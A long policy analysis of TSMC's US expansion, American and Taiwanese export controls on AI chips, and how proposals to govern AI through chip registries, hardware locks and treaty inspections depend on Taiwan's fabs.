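TSMC's capital budget for 2026 is $60 billion to $64 billion. At that pace, even the smaller figure of $265 billion would take more than four years to spend if the company built nothing outside the United States.

### How the tariff quotas work

The January deal rewards Taiwanese chipmakers for building in the United States by exempting some chip imports from Section 232 tariffs, which the president can impose on national security grounds under a 1962 trade law. While a company is building new American capacity, it can import up to 2.5 times the planned capacity without paying these tariffs. Once the new plant is complete, the limit falls to 1.5 times its American output.

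Suppose that a company plans a fab for 20,000 wafers a month and that its American customers need 60,000:

| Wafers a month | During construction | After completion |
|---|---|---|
| American output | 0 | 20,000 |
| Tariff-free import quota | 50,000 (2.5 × 20,000) | 30,000 (1.5 × 20,000) |
| Total supply free of the tariff | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Imports above the quota | 10,000 | 10,000 |

When the company finishes the fab, its new American output exactly replaces the import quota it gives up. During construction, imports above the quota still get a reduced tariff rate.

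To avoid the tariff altogether, the company would need American capacity equal to 40% of its American sales, or 24,000 wafers a month in this example. Lutnick has named 40% as a target, although he was speaking of Taiwan's whole supply chain. The match may be a coincidence, but the quota encourages each company to build capacity equal to that share of its own American sales. It also encourages companies to announce fabs early, because they receive a quota for planned capacity years before a fab makes anything.

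The example assumes that officials count wafers. In January, Baker McKenzie noted that the implementation details were still to come. An important one is how to treat chips that enter the United States inside servers and phones from other countries. If the tariff did not cover them, the quota would give TSMC much less reason to build.

### What Arizona makes in late 2026

TSMC has one working fab in Arizona, which has made 4 nm chips in high volume since late 2024. TSMC says yields there are comparable to those in Taiwan. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that Apple expects to get more than 100 million chips from the fab in 2026, for iPhones, iPads, watches and other products. AMD has tested and approved server processors made there. Nvidia and TSMC celebrated the fab's first Blackwell wafer in October 2025.

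The other plants are at very different stages. The table combines TSMC's own schedule with details from Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*:

| Plant | Process | Latest known stage | Start of volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fab 1 | 4 nm | Working | Late 2024 |
| Fab 2 | 3 nm | Building complete; machines going in | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Fab 3 | 2 nm and A16 | Under construction; machines from September 2027 | By 2030 |
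| Fab 4 | 2 nm and A16 | Site preparation in July 2026 | No date |
| Fab 5 | Newer than A16 | Groundbreaking in December 2026 | No date |
| First packaging plant | – | Early construction | No date |

Fab 2 matters most for AI in the next few years, because Fab 1 cannot make 3 nm accelerators such as Google's TPUv7. Fab 2 is ahead of its official schedule. NIST, the US agency that published the plans for the CHIPS Act grants, had expected production there to begin in 2028. According to Focus Taiwan, Wei moved the date to the second half of 2027 in January because American customers had urged TSMC to go faster. In October he narrowed it to the third quarter.

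Fab 3 could also start early. Its machines are due to arrive in September 2027, and Fab 2 is getting its machines a little less than a year before it begins production. If Fab 3 takes about as long, it could start in the second half of 2028. Some reports in 2025 said it would begin mass production in 2027, but that now looks impossible. In July, an executive named a shortage of construction labour in Arizona as a remaining problem, according to Zheng.

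Accelerator processors made in Arizona still go to Taiwan for packaging, but phone chips need simpler packages, which plants in several countries can provide. TSMC began early construction of its first American packaging plant in 2026 but has not said which chips the plant will handle. It has also signed a ten-year agreement with Amkor, an American packaging company, to expand advanced packaging in Arizona (Chen, 2026, *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*). Under the agreement, TSMC will buy packaging and testing services from Amkor (Evertiq, 2026, *TSMC partners with Amkor to accelerate advanced packaging in US*). Amkor plans to open its own Arizona plant in early 2028, so a large supply of accelerators both made and packaged in the United States is unlikely before then.

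The opening of these packaging plants matters more to the security of the AI supply than the groundbreaking of a fifth fab. As reported in Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026), the December announcement promises "on-site advanced packaging" and every process from 4 nm to A14, the generation after 2 nm, but gives no dates.

### How large the American share could become

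The published forecasts range from under 15% to 50%, but they measure different things:

| Source and date | What the share measures | When | US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, 2025 and July 2026 | TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and newer | Once all announced fabs are complete | About 30% |
| Lien Hsien-ming, January 2026 | TSMC's output of its most advanced chips | Early 2029 | Under 15% |
| TrendForce, March 2025 | All foundries' advanced capacity | 2030 | 22% (Taiwan 58%) |
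| Lutnick, January 2026 | Taiwan's chip supply chain | Early 2029 | 40% |
| Lutnick, September 2025 | Chip production split between the US and Taiwan | No date | 50% |

Lutnick's two figures are political targets, while the others are estimates that do not contradict each other. TrendForce counts all foundries in the United States, so its share includes American production by TSMC's rivals. It also made its forecast before TSMC's July 2026 expansion.

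Lien, who heads the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research in Taipei, gave the lowest estimate in IntelliNews' *Limited shift of TSMC's advanced chips to US expected* (2026). He thought it would be difficult to bring Fab 3 into mass production by 2029. TSMC's newer schedule makes that prediction look somewhat too pessimistic, but his estimate may still be right, because a new fab needs another one to two years to reach full production after mass production begins. TSMC is aiming for 165,000 wafers a month at 3 nm, and its plans imply about 260,000 at 2 nm and newer by the end of 2028. Arizona would have to make about 64,000 wafers a month to reach 15% of the combined total, which is 1.6 times what Intel's main 18A fab should produce when it is complete. By early 2029, Fab 3 would have been running for a few months at best.

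TSMC gives no date for its own 30% figure, which has stayed about the same while its plans have grown substantially. In 2025, TSMC already expected to have 30% of its 2 nm and more advanced capacity in Arizona, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips*. At the time, it planned six fabs there, four of them for 2 nm or newer processes. City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* says the July 2026 expansion will add four more such fabs, but still gives the share as around 30%.

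Arizona's share can stay at 30% with twice as many of these fabs only if TSMC has also doubled its plans elsewhere. If all fabs are the same size, a 30% share means about nine fabs elsewhere when Arizona has four, and about 19 when it has eight. The city may instead have repeated an old figure. If TSMC had not enlarged its plans for Taiwan, eight fabs in Arizona would give the United States about 46% of the total.

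TSMC's October earnings call suggests that 30% is closer. 张 reported that the company plans 13 new fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next few years. That would put 28% to 32% of the new plants abroad, including those outside the United States. For 3 nm chips, TSMC plans to open two more fabs in Tainan by mid-2028, one in Arizona and one in Japan. It is also converting 5 nm machines in Taiwan to 3 nm. Tainan, already the most important place for making AI accelerators, will account for even more of their production.

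### Growth in Taiwan with a smaller share

Taiwan can lose market share every year and still make more chips. If it now has all the capacity of a certain type and its share falls to *s*, its own capacity still grows if total capacity grows by more than a factor of 1/*s*. For example, if its share falls to 70%, its capacity stays the same when total capacity grows by about 43%.

TSMC's 2 nm capacity should be about 90,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, all of it in Taiwan. Two years of growth at the company's target of 70% a year would raise the total to about 260,000. The table shows what different shares of that total would mean, although Arizona will not have anything like half of it by then:

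| Taiwan's share | Total at which Taiwan's capacity stays at 90,000 | Taiwan's capacity if the total is 260,000 | Change from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 106,000 | 221,000 | +146% |
| 70% | 129,000 | 182,000 | +102% |
| 60% | 150,000 | 156,000 | +73% |
| 50% | 180,000 | 130,000 | +44% |

At TSMC's target rate of growth, even Lutnick's 50-50 split would leave Taiwan with more 2 nm capacity than it has now. But if demand for AI chips collapsed and the total stayed at 90,000, the same split would halve Taiwan's capacity. Taiwan's government and TSMC can therefore accept American expansion much more easily during a boom.

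On the same figures, if Taiwan's fabs stopped when Arizona had 30% of the newest capacity, the world would keep that 30%, whereas today it would keep none. But it would lose 182,000 wafers a month, twice as many as it would lose at the end of 2026. The United States would have a reserve for its most urgent needs, such as military systems and some AI development, but the shock to the rest of the economy could be larger than it would be now.

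### The debate in Taiwan

Taiwanese companies need their government's approval for large investments abroad, and the government uses this power to keep the newest processes at home. In late 2025 officials described the rule as "N-2", meaning that a fab abroad may use only processes at least two generations behind the newest one in Taiwan. The earlier N-1 rule required a gap of only one generation. Fab 1 complied with N-1 when it began making 4 nm chips, which belong to the 5 nm family, because TSMC's newest process in Taiwan was then 3 nm.

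Whether Arizona's future plants meet the stricter rule depends on what counts as a generation. TSMC makes 2 nm chips in Taiwan, and TrendForce reported that A16 production would start there in the second half of 2026. A16 uses the same transistors as the 2 nm process but delivers power to them differently. If officials count A16 as a separate generation, 3 nm production in Arizona in 2027 will be two generations behind and meet the rule. If they count it as a version of 2 nm, Arizona will be only one generation behind and break the rule. The same question will arise when Fab 3 starts making 2 nm chips, probably after A14 has entered production in Taiwan. Making A16 in Arizona then would break the rule under either count, unless TSMC was already producing something newer than A14 in Taiwan.

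The rule restricts American production of AI chips less than it seems to. AI accelerators rarely use the newest process, so TSMC could make fairly recent ones in Arizona and still comply. The rule does more to protect Taiwan's research lead and its production of the newest phone and computer processors than to protect its share of the AI chip supply.

Many people in Taiwan worry about "hollowing out", meaning that factories, suppliers and engineers will gradually leave and the island will become less important. After TSMC's announcement in March 2025, former president Ma Ying-jeou accused the government of handing over the company as protection money. Chinese state media make a similar argument, for different reasons. The fear has some basis, since the January deal also promises Taiwanese help in setting up industrial parks in the United States, which could draw suppliers as well as fabs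 away from Taiwan.

TSMC's construction plans do not yet show production moving to the United States. The company is building more than twice as many plants in Taiwan as abroad. Its Arizona site has about 3,500 employees and should eventually have 18,000, while TSMC employs tens of thousands in Taiwan. In February 2026 Cheng said she had told American officials that moving 40% of Taiwan's chip capacity would be impossible, because the industry was a network of companies that had developed over decades and could not simply relocate. She describes the investments as extending Taiwan's industry rather than relocating it.

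Supporters of the investments also argue that American fabs will give the United States a larger stake in Taiwan. The main reason to believe this is that the Arizona fabs depend on TSMC's research in Taiwan. If TSMC lost its laboratories and headquarters there, the American fabs might keep making existing chips for some time, but they would have trouble introducing the next process. Apple, AMD and Nvidia, whose leaders all praised the expansion in December, would then have billions of dollars in orders at plants that were falling behind.

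This dependence will weaken if the plan succeeds. Wei has said that TSMC wants an "independent Gigafab cluster" in Arizona, according to a copy of his remarks on SemiWiki, and the plan includes packaging and research as well as fabs. The more independent Arizona becomes, the less the United States would lose if Taiwan's production were cut off. But the American interest in the island's chips would take a long time to disappear. If the United States got 30% of its newest chips at home and the rest from Taiwan, it would still have a serious shortage in a war. The silicon shield would weaken but still exist.

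Lutnick expects the opposite effect on American willingness to help, because a country with its own supply would be freer to defend Taiwan without fearing an immediate shortage. That is possible, but it assumes that the United States would want to defend the island for reasons other than chips. If those reasons are weak, a secure American supply should make intervention less likely.

### Whether the United States has coerced Taiwan

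American tariff policy towards Taiwan was coercion, in the sense of threatening to harm someone unless they do what you want. Before the January deal, the United States had a 20% duty on Taiwanese goods and was considering separate tariffs on chips. It offered relief from both in return for investment. Lutnick said in January that chipmakers that did not build in the United States could face a 100% tariff. Taiwan was also in a poor position to refuse, because it relies on the United States for weapons and would need its help in a war.

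But Taiwan rejected the 50-50 split and the 40% target, and it still got lower duties and the quotas. The credit guarantees cost its government much less than the headline figure, and the deal does not require TSMC to close any fabs in Taiwan.

It is harder to tell how much the pressure changed TSMC's own decisions. President Lai said in March 2025 that Washington had not pressured the company, though he had good reason to avoid a quarrel with Washington. In the July 2026 announcement, the Commerce Department presents the investment as a result of the January deal, while Wei says it serves "strong multi-year demand" from American customers. Both explanations can be true. Most of TSMC's revenue comes from American customers, and some of them want a second source of supply outside Taiwan.

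Cost alone would probably not have led TSMC to Arizona, since the company expects its overseas fabs to lower its gross margin by nearly two percentage points in 2026, or about $3.5 billion on that year's expected revenue, and by three to four points in the coming years as more American fabs start up. It is also considering Texas as another site and has discussed running a factory for Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip project. TSMC can afford this expansion because its customers have few other suppliers. A smaller company under the same pressure might have had to choose between paying the tariff and shrinking its operations at home.

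## Who decides which customers TSMC may serve

American export controls limit who can buy the chips TSMC makes. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes most of the rules. These rules apply in Taiwan because the United States claims authority over chips that foreign factories make with American equipment or software. TSMC has to determine whether they cover each order. Taiwan also has its own export law, which overlaps only partly with the American one.

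The first big test was Huawei, TSMC's second-largest customer in 2019 after Apple. In May 2020 BIS extended its restrictions on Huawei to chips from foreign foundries. TSMC stopped taking new orders from the company and ended shipments that September. Huawei had to turn to SMIC, whose processes were years behind TSMC's. In about four months, the United States had cut off one of the world's largest chip buyers from the best foundry, though it controlled no fabs in Taiwan.

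### How TSMC's chips reached Huawei

Four years later, in October 2024, TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, one of Huawei's AI accelerators, and found a processor die (a single chip cut from a wafer, before packaging) that TSMC had made. TechInsights told TSMC, which informed the US government. The design matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to the bitcoin-mining company Bitmain. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied any business relationship with Huawei.

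No government has published a count of the dies. Gregory Allen of CSIS wrote in March 2025 that, according to government officials, TSMC had made more than two million and Huawei had all of them. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, estimated nearly three million. Huawei's next accelerator, the 910C, uses two dies, and an industry source told Allen that about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging. Two to three million dies would be enough for roughly 750,000 to 1.1 million working accelerators, if Huawei could get enough memory for them. In June 2025 the head of BIS told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. At that rate, Huawei would have needed about four to six years to make as many accelerators by itself.

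Sophgo would have needed between 31,000 and 46,000 wafers for its order, assuming each yielded about 65 good dies, which is plausible for such a large processor. That is well under 1% of the roughly 13 million wafers TSMC shipped in 2024, so the order could easily go unnoticed there even though it mattered a great deal to Huawei. In its next annual report, TSMC told investors that its position in the supply chain limits what it can know about the final users of its chips.

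The case became known only because an outside firm took apart the finished product, and by then Huawei probably had most of the dies. In November 2024, the United States ordered TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with AI chips at 7 nm and below. In April 2025, Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

### The transistor test of January 2025

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Sophgo to its Entity List, which bars suppliers from serving listed companies without a licence. The same week, BIS published a rule meant to prevent a similar case, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Foundries had previously relied heavily on what customers said about their chips, but the rule required them to presume that any logic chip at 16/14 nm or newer was a restricted AI chip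 unless they could show otherwise.

The rule applies to two types of company. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* describes them as those that create circuits on wafers, such as TSMC, and those that assemble and test chips for others, such as ASE. It gave them three ways to overcome the presumption:

- The designer is on an American list of approved companies, or has temporary "authorized" status, which is open to companies from Taiwan and allied countries but not to Chinese ones.
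- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China, and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved packaging company outside China confirms the same thing.

Designers with temporary status were supposed to apply for full approval by April 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) extended the deadline to 31 December.

To estimate the number of transistors, the foundry multiplies the area of each die by the transistor density of its manufacturing process and adds up the results for the whole package. The densities and sizes below are rounded, but they show how the test worked:

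| Chip | Million transistors per mm² | Area | Estimated transistors | Under 30 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI processor, 7 nm | 90 | 600 mm² | 54 billion | No |
| Smaller AI processor, 7 nm | 90 | 300 mm² | 27 billion | Yes |
| Phone processor, 3 nm | 200 | 110 mm² | 22 billion | Yes |
| Largest possible single die, 16 nm | 29 | 850 mm² | 25 billion | Yes |

TSMC knows the size and process of every chip it makes, so a customer could not pass a test based on them by lying about a chip's performance. A die as large as those in Huawei's accelerators would easily have failed such a test.

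But the test did not depend on what a chip was for. A Chinese designer could split a large AI processor into two smaller ones, have each packaged separately and connect them inside a server. The pair would be slower and use more power than a single large chip, but TSMC could legally make both. The limit for chips without high-bandwidth memory was also due to rise to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

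### What changed in November 2026

BIS closed most of this route on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), foundries and packaging companies now have fewer ways to overcome the presumption that a chip is restricted when its designer is neither approved nor authorized. TSMC can no longer clear certain Chinese designs by checking their technical features and must treat them as restricted unless BIS grants a licence or an exception applies.

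The rule took effect three days after BIS filed it for public inspection. BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents the rule as a way to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips through data centres abroad, and does not mention foundries. Washington can evidently change which customers TSMC may serve within a week, and need not mention the change when it publicises the rule.

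Independent packaging and testing firms had been an important part of the old route. *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026) reports that some Chinese companies got these firms to confirm that their chips were unrestricted, then received the chips without a licence. The South Korean newspaper ETNews (2026) adds that BIS wanted to stop Chinese companies from ordering through shell companies in other countries. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts qualifying American-owned customers.

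According to The Straits Times, TSMC has said it will comply. Its halt on affected orders at 16 nm and below covers a much wider range of chips than the 7 nm limit of 2024. TSMC is also checking who ultimately owns its customers and what route the chips take after leaving the fab. Ownership checks should help expose shell companies, but they might not have caught Sophgo, which Huawei is not known to have owned. Checking where the dies went would have had a better chance, if TSMC could follow them past the first delivery address.

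Phone chips are the main products affected unintentionally. The processor in the table above would have passed the transistor test, but a Chinese phone company may now need a licence for it. Morales (2026) says in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* that chips for televisions and cars are also at risk. 박 reports that an industry source expected Washington to approve consumer phone chips but thought waiting for licences could still disrupt production significantly.

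Chinese designers cannot avoid the rule by moving to Samsung, because Samsung also uses American equipment. Samsung has paused some shipments too. 박 names Baidu's chip unit Kunlun and TikTok's owner ByteDance among Samsung's Chinese customers. Neither TSMC nor Samsung has disclosed how many chips it is holding back.

TSMC can afford to lose these orders. Customers in mainland China provided 7% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to media reports cited by Global Times. That was about $2.5 billion, and the new rule affects only part of it. TSMC depends far more on American customers and machines, so it has strong commercial reasons to follow US rules even when they are inconvenient.

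### Taiwan's own controls

The United States put Huawei on its Entity List in 2019, but Taiwan did not add Huawei and SMIC to its own list until June 2025. Taiwanese companies now need government permission to do business with either. Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026) reports that the decision followed years of American warnings that Huawei was helping China's military.

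Sending AI chips to other Chinese customers does not necessarily break Taiwanese law. China is on Taiwan's list of restricted destinations for strategic goods, but the entry covers only 12 categories of chipmaking equipment and not chips themselves, as Taiwan's Public Television Service (2026) explained in *立院公聽會討論修貿易法*. Officials can warn exporters that they may be violating American rules, but until Taiwan changes its law, prosecutors have to find some other offence to charge.

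In May 2026, Taiwan made its first known detentions of suspected AI chip smugglers, on a charge of falsifying documents. Investigators believed the suspects had sent at least one batch of servers to Japan and then on to Hong Kong. Prosecutors in the port city of Keelung have charged eight people in a case involving AI servers from the American company Super Micro.

TSMC's checks on its customers cannot prevent this kind of smuggling. In the Sophgo case, the problem was who had ordered the dies. Here, TSMC makes the chips for Nvidia, an approved designer, and smugglers divert them after other companies have built them into servers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has acknowledged to the US Congress that smugglers are moving the company's powerful chips abroad. On 4 December Nvidia said it was re-examining certain shipments in Taiwan, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Taiwan reviews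 chip export controls after Nvidia scandal*.

Taiwan plans to make unlicensed exports of AI chips and servers to China a crime. The plan became public in June 2026, during trade talks with the United States. It would cover every customer in China, not just blacklisted companies, and would probably apply to chips above a certain level of processing power. Economy minister Kung Ming-hsin said on 17 June that work on changing the law had begun but several ministries still had to agree, according to the Taiwanese site TechNews (2026).

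Kung confirmed in October that AI servers and advanced chips would join the control list. Offenders could get up to five years in prison, a fine of about $92,500, or both, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. The fine alone would hardly deter anyone, because a single server with eight advanced Nvidia GPUs can cost several times as much. Some legislators have proposed higher fines, longer sentences, confiscation of profits and a ban on evading the controls through third countries.

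Experts at a legislative hearing on 2 November disagreed about whether Taiwan needs a new law. Lin Chin-fu, a law professor at National Tsing Hua University, thought the ministry could publish a longer list under its existing powers. Wang Guo-chen of the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research wanted legislation that could respond more quickly to changes in the chip supply chain. The ministry plans to align Taiwan's rules with the American controls on foreign-made chips (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment*). But when Kung confirmed the plan in October, he gave no starting date (Liberty Times, 2026). On 6 December, the ministry said only that it was still "reviewing supporting measures".

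Taipei has also tried using chip exports in a dispute of its own. In 2025 it restricted exports to South Africa during an argument over the location of Taiwan's representative office, its de facto embassy there. It reversed the decision two days later. Lin Chia-lung, the foreign minister, said that Taiwan did not want to use chips as a weapon but would have to respond if others harmed its interests. The quick reversal suggests that Taiwan's leaders were uncomfortable with the measure, but the episode showed that they could restrict chip sales without an American request.

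### Objections from Beijing and Taiwanese industry

In June Chen Binhua, a spokesman for China's Taiwan Affairs Office, accused Taiwan's governing party of "recklessly pushing for economic decoupling" to win American support for independence. He said using the courts to disrupt supply chains would speed up the loss of Taiwan's industrial advantages, according to Taiwan Sun's *Taiwan's DPP slammed for plan to tighten AI chip exports to mainland*. China's response to the 2025 listing of Huawei and SMIC may have been more limited than its language. The month after the listing, it banned exports of dual-use (civilian and military) goods to eight Taiwanese organisations.

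Taiwanese companies have more practical complaints. Industry sources told the United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, that a ban would inevitably raise compliance costs. The American rule of November has already affected server makers. Gigabyte has paused some orders for Southeast Asia, which accounts for 20% to 25% of its server business, while it waits for export licences. The Taiwanese outlet Sun Media (2026) reported in *臺灣研擬收緊先進晶片出口管制* that Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron are working out how much the rule could delay their deliveries. Gigabyte says demand remains strong, so the immediate effect is mostly delay.

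Conflicting American and Chinese laws could be harder to deal with. In April 2026 China introduced rules that allow it to retaliate against foreign sanctions. Wu Chia-hsun of the Chung-Hua Institution warned that Taiwanese engineers living in cities such as Shanghai could be prosecuted or unable to leave China if their employers followed American rules that Beijing considered illegitimate. Many companies could be exposed, because chips and other electronic components make up more than 80% of Taiwan's exports to China.

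Some people in Taiwan support tighter controls but do not want to copy every American decision. A researcher quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026) recommended that Taiwan review the companies Washington listed before 2022 and fill gaps in its own list, without automatically adding every company. Taiwan could then still disagree with Washington, but smugglers might exploit the remaining differences between the two lists.

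### Why Taipei's consent still matters

TSMC would follow most American rules even if Taiwan had no export controls. It followed American restrictions on Huawei for almost five years before Taiwan imposed its own. The Taiwanese government therefore seems, at first sight, to add little to allied export controls.

But Washington needs Taiwan's help to enforce the rules there. BIS can fine TSMC, cut off its American suppliers and deny licences to its customers, but it cannot search offices, seize servers or arrest smugglers in Taiwan. TSMC will cooperate because it has so much to lose, but a shell company that exists only to place one order has much less reason to. Catching such companies depends on Taiwanese customs officers and prosecutors, and on whether their government wants them to pursue the cases.

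Taipei could also obstruct the rules by making it illegal for companies in Taiwan to apply foreign export controls or to give BIS information about their customers. TSMC would then have to break either Taiwanese or American law. No major party in Taiwan is proposing this, and it would be very damaging while the island relies on American weapons and markets. But a government in Taipei that had accepted Beijing's terms might have no choice. China already has laws of this kind and could insist that Taiwan adopt them as part of a settlement.

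A much smaller political change could also weaken the controls. A future Taiwanese government that wanted better relations with Beijing could leave chips off the control list or give smuggling cases a low priority. TSMC would still have to refuse restricted orders, but American officials would have more trouble detecting another case like Sophgo's.

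## What plans for governing AI through chips assume about Taiwan

Present export controls require TSMC to find out who its customers are and turn some of them away. Many proposals for governing AI would go further and have manufacturers give every accelerator an identity, build meters or locks into it, or let foreign inspectors count the wafers. Both the controls and the proposals depend on a cooperative fab operator and a government willing to enforce the rules where the fabs are.

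### One company and one island

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the reasoning behind many later proposals. It relies on the physical properties that make chips easier to regulate than data or algorithms, and on the concentration of the supply chain, which lets a regulator looking for chips start with one foundry.

Concentration in this sense concerns the number of companies, whereas Taiwan's problem is where the chips are made. If TSMC made half its chips in Arizona, a regulator would still deal with only one foundry company, but a blockade would do less harm. A dozen rival foundries in Taiwan would be harder to regulate and just as exposed to a blockade. Writers often mix the two measures. Sastry and colleagues cite TSMC's share of the foundry market at 10 nm and below, about 90% in 2020. *Artificial Intelligence*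 (2026), a study of chokepoints in the supply chain, lists Taiwan's former 92% share of leading-edge production beside the shares of single companies.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that the supply chain could change and become harder to govern. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 tools by how ready they are and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. Meters that count a chip's calculations, for example, would take leading chip companies 18 months to four years to develop, and new chips would need another four years to spread widely enough. Work that started today would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari warns that chipmaking may be less concentrated by then, and that a system that ignores this is "building on a foundation it cannot control".

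The change Ansari describes would be gradual and come mainly from the growth of China's own chip industry. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls speed up that growth and very lax ones let smuggling persist. A war over Taiwan could remove the foundation of plans to govern AI through chips within days, long before anyone had built a replacement.

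Hendrycks and colleagues plan for that possibility more directly. They want governments to track AI chips as they track enriched uranium, and to subsidise domestic fabs so that the supply no longer depends on Taiwan. They compare the subsidies to the Manhattan Project, which built enrichment plants at Oak Ridge as well as the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos.

### Tools that act on new chips

Governments can intervene before a chip exists by deciding who may buy the machines that make it. At the next stage, they can require licenses at the fab, as the American rules that followed the Sophgo leak do. Licensing can stop a forbidden order but does not control where the chip goes after it leaves the fab.

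In the chip registry that Sastry and colleagues describe, the manufacturer gives each AI chip an identifier, and everyone who later sells or transfers the chip reports doing so to a common ledger. Auditors compare the ledger with the chips they find, so they can trace a missing chip to its last registered owner. The system fails if a fab makes "ghost chips" that it never registers. Sastry and colleagues think this is unlikely because so few organisations can build an advanced fab. Ansari notes that fewer than two dozen plants could make chips below 14 nm in 2023. As a safeguard, Sastry and colleagues suggest monitoring the fabs' equipment and purchases of materials.

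Designers could also build controls into the chip itself. One design that Ansari reviews spreads 10,000 small security blocks across an accelerator. Each has fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would add at most 400 million to the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100, or 0.5%. Each block has an allowance that runs down as the chip works. When the allowance reaches zero, the block disables part of the chip until the owner gets a new licence with a valid digital signature.

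The key for checking that signature is part of the chip's permanent circuitry, which the photomasks define. Someone who ran the fab and could make new masks could therefore substitute their own key and issue the licences. Ansari worries more about a state tampering with chips during design, fabrication or packaging than about attacks on individual chips, because one change would affect a whole production run.

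A location check needs less new hardware. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds cannot be more than 300 kilometres away. Delaying the answer can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. According to Ansari, a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, and the H100 already has security features that could support the check. Hendrycks and colleagues expect an accuracy of tens to hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. The Taiwan Strait is only about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point, so telling Taiwan from the mainland would require accuracy in the tens of kilometres.

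Sastry and colleagues also discuss two ways to control total supply. A quota would limit how many AI chips manufacturers may produce each year. A "compute reserve" would have governments buy most of the newest chips at market prices and release them in stages. In one example, the reserve fills half of each order and holds the other half until a review six months later. Both schemes need authority over nearly all production, which today means authority over what TSMC makes in Taiwan.

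### Tools that act on installed chips

Once a chip is running in a data centre, regulators can require its owner to report it without the fab's help. In October 2023 an American executive order did this for clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, equal to about 50,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so reporting requirements can also disappear quickly, though for reasons unrelated to Taiwan.

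Cloud companies can check who rents their chips and what they use them for. Outside China, Amazon, Microsoft and Google own most of the data centres that can train large models, so only a few firms would need to do most of the checking. They already record each customer's use for billing. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who try to disguise their work. Customers can also split a job between providers. RAND researchers calculated that the training run for BLOOM, an open language model, could have been hidden as 58 separate jobs.

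Inspectors can also visit data centres and compare the chips there with the owner's declarations. Ansari considers inspections ready to use now, though they require many staff and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

### What a treaty would need from the fabs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes one of the most demanding systems. This draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute aims to stop companies and governments from developing AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. The United States and China would lead the agreement. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Member states would find existing chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor how owners use them. Article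 VI covers fab monitoring.

The draft also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. At half that rate, 16 of them would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. A single wafer has room for roughly 60 processors of that size. Even if half were faulty, one undeclared wafer could provide about 30, nearly twice the limit. Inspectors would therefore have to account for individual wafers at plants that process tens of thousands a month. They could also check packaging plants and memory deliveries, since a processor must be packaged with memory to become a working accelerator.

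Inspectors would also need permission to enter Taiwan. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a treaty negotiated by the United States, China and "any other countries hosting advanced chip manufacturing capability". Members would restrict the advanced hardware they sold to countries outside the treaty, and chips would report their use to an international agency. Taiwan makes these chips, but Beijing would not accept it as a country. Nuclear inspections offer a precedent for getting round this. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected sites in Taiwan for decades, although Taiwan is not a member and Beijing holds China's seat.

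A treaty of this kind might also make Taiwan safer. If Chinese leaders could verify that nobody was building such a system, they would have less of the motive that Powers-Riggs and Bresnick fear could lead them to attack the chip supply.

### Whether pacing AI depends on a chip lead

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed slowing AI development without stopping it. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) sets out three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) adds principles for legislation, including risk assessments, audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself.

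The measures inside companies don't depend on chip factories. An evaluator can read a company's records wherever its chips came from, and a law can limit training on old chips as well as new ones. But Amodei also wants the United States to keep its lead while it slows down, and would combine talks with China with "holding the line on export controls". He opposes a complete halt, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. His plan therefore assumes that the United States is far enough ahead to slow down somewhat without losing its lead.

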